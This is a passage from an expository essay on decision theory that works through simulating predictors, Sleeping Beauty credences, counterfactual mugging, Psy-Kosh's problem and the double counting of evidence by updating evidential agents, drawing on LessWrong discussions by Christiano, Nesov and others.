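The credences are less obvious if the predictor only sometimes runs a simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it runs no simulation and fills box B with probability 0.5. A one-boxer then finds the box full with probability 0.75 and a two-boxer with probability 0.25, so the predictor is 75% accurate.

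This gives the problem the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 article. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2 because she knew she would wake at least once, so waking has taught her nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

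Facing the boxes, the agent could be in any of three positions. Let L be the large prize and S the small one.

| Position | Thirder's credence | Halfer's credence | Effect of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent, no simulation (heads) | 1/3 | 1/2 | loses S |
| Simulated agent (tails) | 1/3 | 1/4 | gains L |
| Real agent, after a simulation (tails) | 1/3 | 1/4 | loses S |

A thirder who reasons causally takes one box if L/3 > 2S/3, that is, if the large prize is more than twice the small one. UDT gives the same condition, because one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 0.5 and is therefore better when 0.5 × L > S. A halfer takes one box only if L/4 > 3S/4, so the large prize must be more than three times the small one.

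The UDT agent, the thirder and the halfer all one-box when the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000, but the halfer takes both boxes when they are $2,500 and $1,000. With these smaller prizes, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 under the prior and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so a UDT agent one-boxes. The thirder also one-boxes, because her three positions give one-boxing an advantage of ($2,500 − $2,000)/3, or about $167. The halfer calculates that advantage as 0.25 × $2,500 − 0.75 × $1,000 = −$125, so she two-boxes, although before the problem began she would have preferred a policy of one-boxing.

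The thirder's $167 and UDT's $250 differ only by a constant factor. Under the prior, the expected number of choices is 1.5, with one made by the real agent and an average of half a choice made by a simulation. Multiplying the thirder's advantage per choice by 1.5 gives $250.

A halfer's choice also depends on how the predictor's errors arise. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent once and then reverses the result with probability 0.25, so it is still 75% accurate under both policies. Every outcome of the random process then contains one real and one simulated agent, so halfers and thirders both give credence 1/2 to being the simulation. If the simulated agent one-boxes, the chance of a full box rises by 0.5, so halfers and thirders both one-box if 0.5 × 0.5 × L > 0.5 × S, or L > 2S. If L is $2,500 and S is $1,000, the halfer one-boxes against this predictor and two-boxes against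 the one that tosses a coin, even though each policy gives her the same chances of each payoff in both cases.

None of this proves that 1/3 is the right credence for Beauty. It shows that thirding is the one that works for an agent that reasons causally and wants to end up with the UDT policy. (An evidential agent with the same credences would count the benefit of one-boxing more than once.)

### The general theorem

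Cooper and colleagues examine how widely the match holds using a model in which any number of "dependants" respond to the agent's policy. These may be predictors, copies or similar people. Each dependant has a dependence function F, which gives the probabilities of the dependant's acts for every policy the agent might have. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, an exact copy has F(p) = p and the 75% predictor has F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

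In this model, a causal agent looks for a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else can't do better by acting differently in its present position. To weigh the positions it might be in, the agent uses a generalised form of thirding (also called the self-indication assumption), in which its credence in each position is proportional to how often it expects that position to occur.

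By the theorem, if every dependence function is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable in this sense if and only if no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the policy's prior expected utility at a positive rate. The policy with the highest prior expected utility always meets this condition. The theorem assumes that the agent can randomise, that dependants randomise independently each time they act, and that the problem is certain to end.

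This holds for roughly the same reason that $167 and $250 agree. A small change in policy affects expected utility at every position where the policy has an influence. The total effect is the sum of these effects, each weighted by how often its position occurs. The causal agent divides this sum by the total number of positions it expects, which is positive, so the sign stays the same.

But a policy can pass the test without being the best. Jessica Taylor had already proved in 2016, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, that for a simpler class of problems the causal condition is necessary but not sufficient for a UDT policy. (CDT and SIA stand for causal decision theory and the self-indication assumption.) For example, suppose the predictor runs two simulations and fills box B only if both one-box. An agent that expects to two-box will reason that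 if it is one of the simulations, the other will two-box anyway, so its own choice makes no difference. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. So it two-boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that expects to one-box also has no reason to switch, and it gets $1,000,000.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which even the worst policy passes. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora each decide whether to cooperate by not testifying against the other. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if, for each decision, she simulated Dorothea three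 times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. The two decisions would involve six simulations in total, so Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being a simulation and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

The ratifiable values of p are 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88, with prior expected utilities of about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The third utility is the highest that any policy achieves, and the second is the lowest. To pick the right policy, Dorothea has to compare whole policies, as a UDT agent does from the start.

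### Predictors that do not simulate anyone

A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the proposal assumes predicting someone requires emulating them completely. This assumption is somewhat plausible if the predictor never fails. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an odd number of letters, so the predictor may need her whole memory. The assumption is much less plausible for a predictor that is right 75% of the time.

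Cooper and colleagues have two ways of dealing with this. In one, the agent can sometimes treat a predictor as if it ran simulations, whatever it really does. This works if and only if the dependence function is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts, since the predictor then behaves as if it sampled the agent's choice a fixed number of times and responded to the results. Many arrangements of simulations may fit the same function, and they give the agent different credences but the same ratifiable policies.

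Their second method, which they call "generalised generalised thirding", does without simulations. The agent asks how each dependant's behaviour would respond to a small change in its policy. With two acts, it looks for a weight ρ and a function τ such that, for small ε,

F(p + ε(p′ − p)) ≈ F(p) + ε × ρ × (τ(p′) − F(p)).

As the policy moves from p towards p′, the dependant's behaviour moves towards τ(p′) at ρ times the rate. The agent multiplies the expected number of times the dependant acts by ρ to get its credence in being that dependant, and uses τ to work out what its own act would do in the dependant's position.

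For the 75% predictor, the agent can set ρ to 1 and let τ be 0.75 for one-boxing and 0.25 for two-boxing. It then gives credence 1/2 to being the forecast, where one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 0.5. The agent therefore again prefers one-boxing when L is more than twice S. The result is the same whether the forecast came from a simulation, a brain scan or a questionnaire, provided that it depends on the agent's policy to this extent.

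The agent may even give credence to being something whose observations differ from its own. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear differently coloured shoes. If each twin considers only positions that match the colour she sees, she knows which twin she is, and causal reasoning leads her to defect. The same would happen in Newcomb's problem if the simulation left out a detail that the agent could check. Generalised generalised thirding avoids this because it assigns credence according to dependence, regardless of what the agent sees.

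The method breaks down if a dependence function jumps. Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. This creates a jump because an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.999 gets an empty box, while an agent that is certain to one-box gets a full one. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs lets a causal agent follow the best policy. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, sees its own act as making the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to positions that cannot occur under its policy.

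The theorem also doesn't specify what should count as dependence. Cooper and colleagues calculate prior expected utility by conditioning on the policy, as an evidential theorist would. If a predictor uses the agent's genes, a correlation between genes and choices can therefore enter F and make one-boxing the best policy. A UDT agent would probably two-box in this case, as it would against the nationality predictor. The agent must decide how the forecast depends on its policy before it can assign any credence to being the forecast, so the simulation argument doesn't supply the mathematical intuition that Dai left undefined.

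### Unknown details and abrupt changes

An older objection, which readers made in LessWrong discussions of Newcomb's problem, is that the agent has no basis for giving probability 1/2 to being the simulation, rather than 1% or 99%. The right probability seems to depend on how many simulations the predictor runs, which the agent is never told. It also seems to change abruptly once the predictor becomes slightly unreliable, because even if a perfect simulation counts as the agent, a faulty one may be somebody else or nobody.

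But these details can change the credences without changing the choice. Suppose a perfect predictor runs a second simulation and ignores the result. A thirder's credence in being the real agent falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and so does her credence in being the simulation the predictor uses. The two credences stay equal, so one-boxing is still better exactly when L exceeds S.

The choice also doesn't have to change abruptly as the predictor gets worse. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability q and otherwise guesses. The thirder's credence in being the simulation is q/(1 + q), which falls smoothly from 1/2 to 0 as q falls from 1 to 0, and she takes one box whenever q × L exceeds S. If noise instead reverses some forecasts, her credence stays at 1/2 and the influence of the simulated choice falls smoothly as the noise increases. The choice changes abruptly only if the agent insists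 on deciding whether each imperfect copy is really her.

The reply works less well in a version of counterfactual mugging that one reader proposed. Omega flips a coin and asks the agent for $101 on tails. On heads, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on tails. Paying has a prior expected value of −$0.50, so a UDT agent refuses. Suppose that on heads Omega also runs two simulations of the agent being asked for the money. A thirder who is asked gives credence 2/3 to being one of the simulations. Her expected gain from paying, 2/3 × $100, is then more than her expected loss, 1/3 × $101, so it seems she should pay.

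If only one of the simulations counts, this double-counts the $100. The thirder has credence 1/3 that she is that simulation, so she refuses. But if Omega pays only when both simulations pay, an agent that expects to pay can correctly regard each simulation as decisive. Paying is then ratifiable, but so is refusing, which is better under the prior. The objection therefore works against an agent that accepts any ratifiable policy, but an agent that picks the best one refuses.

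It is also unclear whether these credences are beliefs. Infinitely many weights can fit the same problem, and the only reason to use them is that they lead to the right policy. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post about evidential decision theory, argues that a rule for self-locating belief needs its own epistemic justification, and that working badly with a particular decision theory doesn't count against it. By that standard, the success of generalised generalised thirding is no evidence that an agent should really believe it might be a forecast.

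### Counterfactual mugging and Psy-Kosh's problem

The same reasoning applies to Nesov's original counterfactual mugging. If Omega simulates the agent's response whenever the coin lands heads, an agent that hears "tails" could be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. With credence 1/2 in each, the agent values paying at $4,950, as UDT does. The agent has in effect not updated on tails, because it would hear the same announcement in a simulation. But in the simulation the announcement would be false, and Nesov's Omega is supposed to be perfectly honest.

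Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, named after the LessWrong user who posed it, produces a similar conflict without simulations or memory loss. Ten people who want to help a charity wait in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin, makes nine of them "deciders" on tails and one on heads, and tells each person only whether they are a decider. If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If every decider says "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

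Before anyone learns whether she is a decider, a policy of saying "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group prefers "nay". But becoming a decider is ordinary evidence for tails and raises its probability to 0.9. If each decider now assumes that the others will choose as she does, "yea" appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. A UDT agent still says "nay". Causal reasoning does not settle which answer to give, because a lone dissenter on tails would cost the charity everything, so each decider should give whichever answer she expects from the others.

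Counterfactual mugging is a limiting case of this problem. Compared with "nay", "yea" gains $300 on tails and loses $600 on heads. Let x be the fraction of people who become deciders on heads, and 1 − x the fraction on tails. A decider who updates gives tails probability 1 − x and values the switch to "yea" at

(1 − x) × $300 − x × $600 = $300 − x × $900.

Under the prior, the switch is worth 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $600 = −$150 for every x.

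| Fraction of deciders on heads | Value of "yea" over "nay" after updating | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −$150 | −$150 |
| 1/3 | $0 | −$150 |
| 1/10 (Psy-Kosh's problem) | $210 | −$150 |
| approaching 0 | approaching $300 | −$150 |

At x = 1/2, becoming a decider gives no evidence about the coin, and the two calculations agree. As x approaches 0, a decider becomes certain of tails and considers only the $300 she gives up by saying "nay". If nobody is left to decide on heads, Omega has to use its forecast of the answer she would have given. Saying "nay" then amounts to paying $300 on tails in return for $600 on heads.

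## What should the agent conclude from a fallible calculator?

An agent that asks an unreliable calculator a mathematical question only has to decide how much weight to give the reading, and can ignore policy dependence. It can easily get this weight wrong by counting the same reading twice.

Suppose the agent gives a statement X a prior probability of 1/2, and its calculator is right 99% of the time, whether X is true or false. Before the agent looks at the display, there are four possibilities.

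| | Calculator shows "true" | Calculator shows "false" |
|---|---|---|
| X is true | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| X is false | 0.005 | 0.495 |

An agent that conditions on seeing "true" discards the "false" column and divides the remaining entries by their total, 0.5, which gives X a probability of 0.99. A UDT agent keeps the whole table and works out what each policy would earn in each cell.

### The calculator bet

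Paul Christiano's post about evidential decision theory (EDT), *EDT with updating double counts*, uses a statement such as "139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159", which means that the square of some whole number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The calculator shows "true", and someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and costs $1,000 if it is false.

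A single agent that conditions on the reading values the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so it refuses. It would accept only if the possible loss were less than $99, which means it bets at odds of up to 99 to 1. Christiano thinks this is clearly the right answer.

He then supposes that the universe is so big that many copies of the agent face the same bet, and that their calculators fail independently. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings. It treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, conditions on its calculator's reading, and chooses as an evidential decision theorist does. Copies with the same reading reason the same way, so if the agent accepts, it can infer that they all accept.

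Let N be the number of copies. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true" and together win $0.99N. If X is false, 0.01N of them see "true" and together lose $10N. The agent has already conditioned on its reading, so it weights these totals by 0.99 and 0.01:

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = $0.8801N.

The bet now looks like a gain of 88 cents per copy, so the agent accepts. It would keep accepting until the possible loss reached $9,801, as if it were about 99.99% sure of X.

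This figure is 99 squared because the agent has used the calculator's reading twice. It first raised the probability of X to 0.99, and then counted 99 times as many betting copies in the case where X is true. It therefore bets as a single agent should after seeing two independent calculators show "true".

With the prior weights, the same bet is worth

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.505N.

The agent refuses, and its break-even loss is $99 again. In general, if the prior probability of X is π and the calculator is right with probability r, an agent that sees "true" should bet at odds of up to π/(1 − π) × r/(1 − r). An agent that counts the reading twice squares r/(1 − r). With a prior of 1/2 and a calculator that is right 90% of the time, it bets at odds of up to 81 to 1 when it should stop at 9 to 1.

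The error occurs only if the copies' readings can differ and the agent adds up their winnings. An agent that cares only about its own money values the bet at −$9.01 after conditioning and refuses. An agent that adds up the winnings also refuses if the calculators share a design fault that has a 1% chance of making them all wrong at once. Either all the copies then see "true" or none do, so counting them adds no evidence about X, and the bet is worth −$9.01 per copy.

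### Which self-locating beliefs avoid the error?

The thirder's rule from Sleeping Beauty weights each possibility by how many copies in it have the agent's observations. Here the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the same as ordinary conditioning gives. A causal agent needs these weights because it counts only the money that its own bet wins or loses. An evidential agent already counts the money of all the matching copies, so using the thirder's weights would count those copies twice.

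One commenter on *EDT with updating double counts* points out that a narrow form of halfing avoids the problem. An agent that follows it rules out only the possibilities in which nobody has its observations, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In a very big universe, some copy of the agent sees "true" whether or not X is true, so the agent rules out nothing, still gives X a probability of 1/2, and therefore gets the same answer as UDT.

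The same rule can fail in a smaller world. The commenters cite a 2017 argument by Vincent Conitzer, in which two Sleeping Beauties share a bank account. One fair coin decides whether the experimenters build a white room or a black room, and a second fair coin decides whether they also build the other one. One Beauty wakes only if there is a white room, and the other only if there is a black room. Both rooms exist with probability 1/2, and each exists alone with probability 1/4.

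A Beauty who wakes in the white room can rule out that only the black room exists, so she assigns a probability of 2/3 to both rooms existing. Suppose someone offers each waking Beauty a bet that pays $1 if both rooms exist and costs $3 otherwise. An evidential Beauty assumes that the other Beauty, if awake, will choose as she does, so she values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, and accepts.

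Suppose that before the experiment the Beauties could also take a bet that pays $2.50 if there is only one room and costs $2.25 if there are two. This has an expected value of 12.5 cents, so they take it. If both rooms exist, the account gains $2 and loses $2.25. If only one exists, it gains $2.50 and loses $3. They lose money either way, although every bet looked favourable when they accepted it. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Under the prior, the bet on waking is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50, so a UDT agent would refuse it.

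### Betting odds as an output

An agent could avoid counting the reading twice either by not conditioning on it or by not adding up the copies' winnings. Christiano gives up conditioning. If an evidential agent cares about everyone like it, and its choice is evidence of theirs, it has to care more about the cases that contain more of these agents. He sees no equally good reason for such an agent to condition on the reading first.

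He says the usual arguments for conditioning are really about decisions. Some count how many observers with the agent's evidence would be right, and others show that an agent with different probabilities would accept a losing set of bets. These arguments constrain how the agent should bet, but they provide much less guidance on which probabilities an impartial agent should use in a calculation that already adds up the results for every copy.

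Many people use "belief" to mean the odds at which someone would bet. Christiano concludes that beliefs in that sense are an output of the decision calculation. The agent inputs a probability of 1/2 for X but bets at 99 to 1, so an observer would say it was 99% confident. Other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, can still constrain the inputs.

Dai's urn example already showed that conditional probabilities can result from a choice of policy. Christiano makes the stronger claim that an evidential agent with impartial values must work this way to bet sensibly. Someone who thinks credences should depend only on evidence could instead conclude that 0.99 is the correct belief and that evidential decision theory misuses it. Both would refuse the bet, so it does not settle which of them is right.

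Another commenter gives an example in which an agent manipulates its own credences. The agent cares only about how much money a charity receives, and can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also create up to 1,000 copies of itself in exactly its present state of mind. Suppose its plan is to buy the ticket and, only if it wins, donate the prize and make the copies. An evidential agent with the thirder's credences then thinks it is probably in a world where the ticket wins, because that world contains 1,001 agents like it. It gives winning a probability of

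(1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.91.

The agent therefore values the plan at $91 and prefers it to a certain $10, even though the plan is worth only $1 under the prior. The copies make the agent more confident that the charity gets the money without benefiting the charity.

The same commenter thinks that reinforcement learning could teach a program to count twice. In the example, a large number N of identical learners all explore in the same way, and each is rewarded according to their total winnings. In every round, a random draw decides whether the learners who saw "true" or those who saw "false" may bet on their own readings. If those with correct readings bet, 0.99N learners each receive a reward of 0.99N. If those with wrong readings bet, 0.01N learners each receive −10N. The positive reinforcement adds up to 0.9801N² and the negative to only 0.1N², so the learners would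 come to accept a bet that together loses them an average of $4.505N a round. The commenter reports no experiment testing this prediction.

### The copies who saw the other answer

One reader disagrees that the evidential agent is making a mistake, and argues that it should accept the bet because its decision really does affect how many copies bet along with it. To illustrate this, the reader changes the problem so that if the agent bets, all N copies bet, each on whatever its own calculator shows. Then 99% of them win and 1% lose, whether X is true or false. The copies lose an average of $9.01 each, so the agent refuses regardless of what it believes about X.

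In the original problem, the copies who saw "false" do not bet. If X is true, nobody loses money. The reader counts this as a real improvement.

Having the copies who saw "false" stay out is an improvement, but too small to justify the bet. The group avoids a loss of $10N if X is true and gives up a gain of $0.99N if X is false. Under the prior this is worth $5N − $0.495N = $4.505N, which only halves the expected loss. The bet becomes profitable if the agent gives a weight of 0.99 to the case where X is true, but whether it may do so is the point in dispute.

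A second reader replies that the whole problem comes from ignoring the copies who saw "false", since the agent can predict their behaviour as easily as the other copies' behaviour. An agent that decides for both groups at once bets at 99 to 1 even after conditioning, but only because the prior is 1/2.

Suppose instead that X has a prior probability of 0.9. A copy that sees "true" should then bet on X at up to 891 to 1, and a copy that sees "false" should bet against X at up to 11 to 1. If the agent makes a single decision for all copies, it arrives at 99 to 1 for both groups, which is too cautious for those that saw "true" and too bold for those that saw "false". A UDT agent can choose a different response to each reading, so it uses the correct odds in both cases. The second reader's remedy also fails if only copies that saw "true" can bet, because the others then have nothing at stake.

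Others have asked whether a calculation that depends on the winnings of other copies counts as evidential decision theory. Christiano replies that "how much money me and my copies earn" is an ordinary outcome. In his example, all the copies live in one universe, so the agent only has to care about people who really exist.

Christiano finds it less clear what an agent should do when this isn't so. In one example, an experimenter splits an agent into copies A and B. If A presses a button, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. As long as neither copy knows which one it is, both press. Once A sees a letter "A" on the wall, it stops pressing if it is selfish but continues if it is updateless. Christiano regards this as a question about the agent's values, or about whom it identifies with. If only one of the copies exists, he suspects the puzzle comes from a confused use of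 the word "exist".

### Counterfactual Calculation

In 2011 Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, posed a problem on LessWrong called "Counterfactual Calculation", in which the agent has to choose for a world that is not its own. The agent is taking a test that asks whether a complicated formula, Q, is even or odd. It gives each answer a prior probability of 1/2 and types Q into a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "even".

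Omega then appears and asks the agent to consider the counterfactual in which the calculator showed "odd", on the same occasion and for the same formula. The agent can write any answer it likes on its own test sheet, and it must also decide which answer Omega will write on the sheet in the counterfactual.

The four probabilities are the same as before, with "even" and "odd" in place of "true" and "false". But there are at least three ways to use them, each with a different result.

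| Calculation | Weight for dictating "even" | Weight for dictating "odd" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on seeing "even" and count one sheet | 0.99 | 0.01 | "even" |
| Condition on seeing "even" and multiply by the share of worlds affected | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | tie |
| Use the prior weights of the cases where the calculator shows "odd" | 0.005 | 0.495 | "odd" |

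Someone who has just looked at the display would naturally dictate "even". Q is the same formula in both worlds and is almost certainly even, so it seems the counterfactual calculator must have malfunctioned.

The tie appears when the agent considers how many worlds its answer affects. Only 1% of calculators show "odd" if Q is even, compared with 99% if Q is odd. The agent therefore has a 99% chance of doing some good in 1% of worlds and a 1% chance of doing the same good in 99% of worlds. One reader who reasoned this way chose "odd" because it was less risky.

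The tie arises because the agent uses the reading twice, as in Christiano's bet. In that bet, the agent's belief and the number of affected copies both favoured X by 99 to 1, and the agent multiplied these ratios. Here the belief favours "even" by 99 to 1, but the number of affected worlds favours "odd" by 99 to 1, so the two cancel.

The prior weights favor dictating "odd" because Omega writes only on the sheets of people whose calculators show "odd", and 99% of those calculators are right. A UDT agent whose calculator shows "even" therefore writes "even" on its own sheet and dictates "odd" for the other, so each sheet matches the calculator in its own world.

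A reader defended this answer by appealing to the problem's symmetry. If an agent that sees "even" should dictate "even" for the worlds with the opposite reading, then an agent that sees "odd" should dictate "odd" for the worlds that show "even". Each would overrule the other on equally good grounds. If two mathematicians had worked out Q long ago and locked the answer in a safe, then whatever that answer was, one of the agents would be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

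### Two ways to write the problem in UDT1.1

McAllister worked through the problem in the comments, using Dai's UDT1.1. He imagined 100 world-programs, 99 with a correct calculator and one with an incorrect one, and measured utility by the number of programs in which the test sheet has the right answer. He compared two policies. Under both, the agent copies its calculator's answer onto its own sheet. If Omega appears, the agent also dictates an answer for the worlds where the calculator showed the opposite result. Under one policy it dictates the same answer it wrote on its own sheet, and under the other it dictates the opposite answer.

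McAllister assigned a probability of 1/2 to Omega making the offer in the worlds with correct calculators. In that case, an agent that dictates its own calculator's reading makes all 100 sheets right. If Omega instead makes the offer in the world with the incorrect calculator, the same policy makes all 100 wrong, so its expected utility is 50. An agent that dictates the opposite answer leaves every sheet matching the calculator in that sheet's world, so 99 are right in either case and the expected utility is 99.

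Nesov accepted the numbers but questioned the probability of 1/2, because Omega appears only where the calculator shows "even", and the calculator is correct in 99% of such cases. McAllister replied that 99% and 1/2 were different kinds of probability. He represented the calculator's reliability by the proportion of world-programs in which it works, and left the parity of Q to the agent's mathematical intuition, M. Q can't be even in some world-programs and odd in others. If Q is even, the calculators that show "even" are the 99 correct ones, and if Q is odd, the only such calculator is the incorrect one. The probability that Omega appears in the worlds with correct calculators is therefore the probability that Q is even, which is 1/2.

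Nesov thought world-programs were the wrong way to represent possibilities. A single program could enumerate the outputs of all the others, so the number of programs can't be important. He preferred to treat execution histories as the possible worlds, including histories in which 2 + 2 = 5, and to have M give the probability that each history is the actual one. On this view, both the parity of Q and the reliability of the calculator belong to M.

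McAllister then rewrote the problem with one world-program. In each history, the calculator is correct with probability 0.99 and, independently, shows "even" with probability 1/2. A sheet with the right answer is worth 1. Dictating the same answer is now worth 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.50, and dictating the opposite answer 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99. These are the earlier results divided by 100, and McAllister described the change as a rearrangement of terms. As with Dai's coin, the 99% can be counted in the utilities or in M, but not both.

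### When does Omega appear?

A reader called FAWS objected that the updateless analysis changed the problem. Q is the same formula in the actual and the counterfactual world, so it must have the same parity in both. Exactly one of the two calculators is wrong, so the agent should not assume that both are right.

Nesov agreed that the parity is the same in both worlds, but the agent doesn't know what it is, so its calculation must allow for both possibilities. He thought FAWS was wrong to use the 99% probability that follows from seeing "even" to evaluate sheets in worlds where the calculator shows "odd".

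They also had different versions of Omega in mind. FAWS assumed that Omega visits one world at random and then applies the agent's answer in every world with the opposite reading. The agent's calculator is then right with probability 0.99, whatever the parity of Q. If the agent dictates its own reading, all the sheets are right with probability 0.99 and all are wrong otherwise. If it lets the other readings stand, 99% of the sheets are certain to be right. On average, 99% of the sheets are right either way, so the tie is correct even for an agent that never conditions.

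Nesov's Omega appears only where the calculator shows "even", so the agent can't assume it was visited at a random calculator. A policy of dictating "even" succeeds only if Q is even. Other rules give other answers, as the table shows. The first two rows give the expected share of all sheets that are right, and the last two give the chance that the one sheet Omega writes on is right.

| Omega's rule | Agent dictates its own reading | Agent dictates the opposite reading | Better policy |
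|---|---|---|---|
| Appears only where the calculator shows "even", and writes on every sheet where it shows "odd" | 0.50 | 0.99 | opposite reading |
| Visits a random world, and writes on every sheet with the opposite reading | 0.99 | 0.99 | tie |
| Visits a random world, finds one world with the opposite reading, and writes on that sheet | 0.99 | 0.01 | own reading |
| Picks two worlds at random, happens to find different readings, and writes on the second sheet | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |

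In the third row, Omega always searches for a contrary reading, so its success in finding one is no evidence about Q. In the last row, the second reading is a fair sample and is as informative as the agent's own. The two equally reliable calculators disagree, so the agent returns to a probability of 1/2.

Each of the three original calculations gives the right answer to some version of the problem. Conditioning and counting one sheet works if Omega seeks out a single sheet with the opposite reading, while weighting by the number of affected worlds works if Omega visits at random and writes on all the opposite sheets. A UDT agent can derive every row of the table from the same prior if its model includes Omega's rule.

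FAWS also warned that an agent can go wrong by leaving out the update without replacing it. Suppose an urn contains either 90% red and 10% blue balls or the reverse, with equal probability. The agent has drawn a red ball and put it back. If it draws again, it gains 1 for a red ball and loses 2 for a blue one. An agent that treats the first draw as a given, but still thinks both mixes are equally likely, values a second draw at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The correct value is 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46, because the second ball has an 82% chance of matching the first.

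A UDT agent avoids the mistake by including the first draw in its calculation. With the mostly red urn, the first ball is red with probability 0.9, and a second draw is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With the mostly blue urn, the first ball is red with probability 0.1, and a second draw is worth 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7. Drawing again after red therefore adds 0.45 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.23 to prior expected utility, so the UDT agent draws again. Dividing 0.23 by the 1/2 probability that the first ball is red gives 0.46, the expected value of a second draw after a red ball. Nesov concluded that not updating never leads to errors, but treating something as fixed when it isn't can.

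### Knowledge from observation and knowledge from reasoning

Nesov already accepted the updateless answer to his own problem but found it unenlightening. On that analysis, an observation gives the agent knowledge only in the sense that the agent should bet a certain way. Yet someone who looks at a reliable calculator seems simply to know the result. Nesov wanted to understand why this knowledge applies in the agent's own world but not in the counterfactual.

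McAllister asked whether the problem would change with a coin in a sealed box and a scanner that is right 99% of the time. Nesov thought it wouldn't, but he had used a formula because an agent can also learn about a formula by reasoning. If the agent had proved that Q is even, it seems it could safely dictate "even" for every world, whatever the calculators there showed.

McAllister doubted that proofs are special. A person who works out that 2 + 2 is even relies on a brain, which is also an imperfect calculator. If a counterfactual version of that person had reached a different answer in his head, McAllister would want the counterfactual test sheet to show that answer.

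A calculation supports part of this. Suppose the agent also works out Q by hand, with a method that is right 99.99% of the time and fails independently of the calculator, and gets "even". If the counterfactual changes only the calculator's reading, the prior weights are

- Q is even: 0.5 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005
- Q is odd: 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00005

The agent should now dictate "even", which the weights favour by about 101 to 1. But if the counterfactual also changes the result of the hand calculation to "odd", the weights overwhelmingly favour "odd". A second calculator with the same reliability would have had the same effect as the hand calculation. The right choice in this example depends on whether the evidence stays the same wherever the agent's choice has consequences. FAWS similarly proposes that an agent may update on inputs that are the same every time its decision procedure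 runs, but must be updateless about the rest.

Even proofs can lead an agent to double count. A comment on *EDT with updating double counts*, with additions from April and May 2026, gives an example with two independent mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, each with a prior probability of 1/2. X is the statement that both are true. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2, and every copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds.

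An agent that has proved Y1 gives X a probability of 1/2. If X is true, both halves have found a proof and will bet on X, but if X is false, only the agent's own half will. If the agent thinks the others will choose as it does, it therefore sees twice as much to gain as to lose and bets on X at odds of up to 2 to 1. Under the prior, however, the break-even odds are 1 to 1. X is true with probability 1/4, in which case all the copies win, and exactly one of the statements is true with probability 1/2, in which case half of the copies lose.

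The three cases in which anyone bets have the same structure as Conitzer's white room, black room and pair of rooms, and the commenter also builds a Dutch book from this example. But the argument requires the agent to believe that its choice is linked to the choices of copies who proved something else. If it decides only for those who proved Y1, it correctly bets at 1 to 1 even after updating on the proof. According to a reply, the argument is not specific to mathematics, since two measurements of cosmological constants could replace the two proofs.

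But an agent can't treat all of its reasoning as readings. To decide how far to trust a proof, it has to reason about the proof's reliability, and at some point it must simply carry out a procedure. McAllister also noticed that a UDT agent can wonder whether Q is even, but doesn't wonder whether one policy has a higher expected utility than another, because it just compares them and acts. Nesov placed logic at the level where the agent performs the algorithm, but said he did not see how to reconcile this with the fact that any way of acquiring knowledge can fail. He had also asked how much of logical knowledge is like observational knowledge, and whether a conclusion the agent reached by reasoning can fail to apply in some counterfactuals. The discussion ended without an answer to either question.

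## What probability should the agent give to a mathematical fact that came out the other way?

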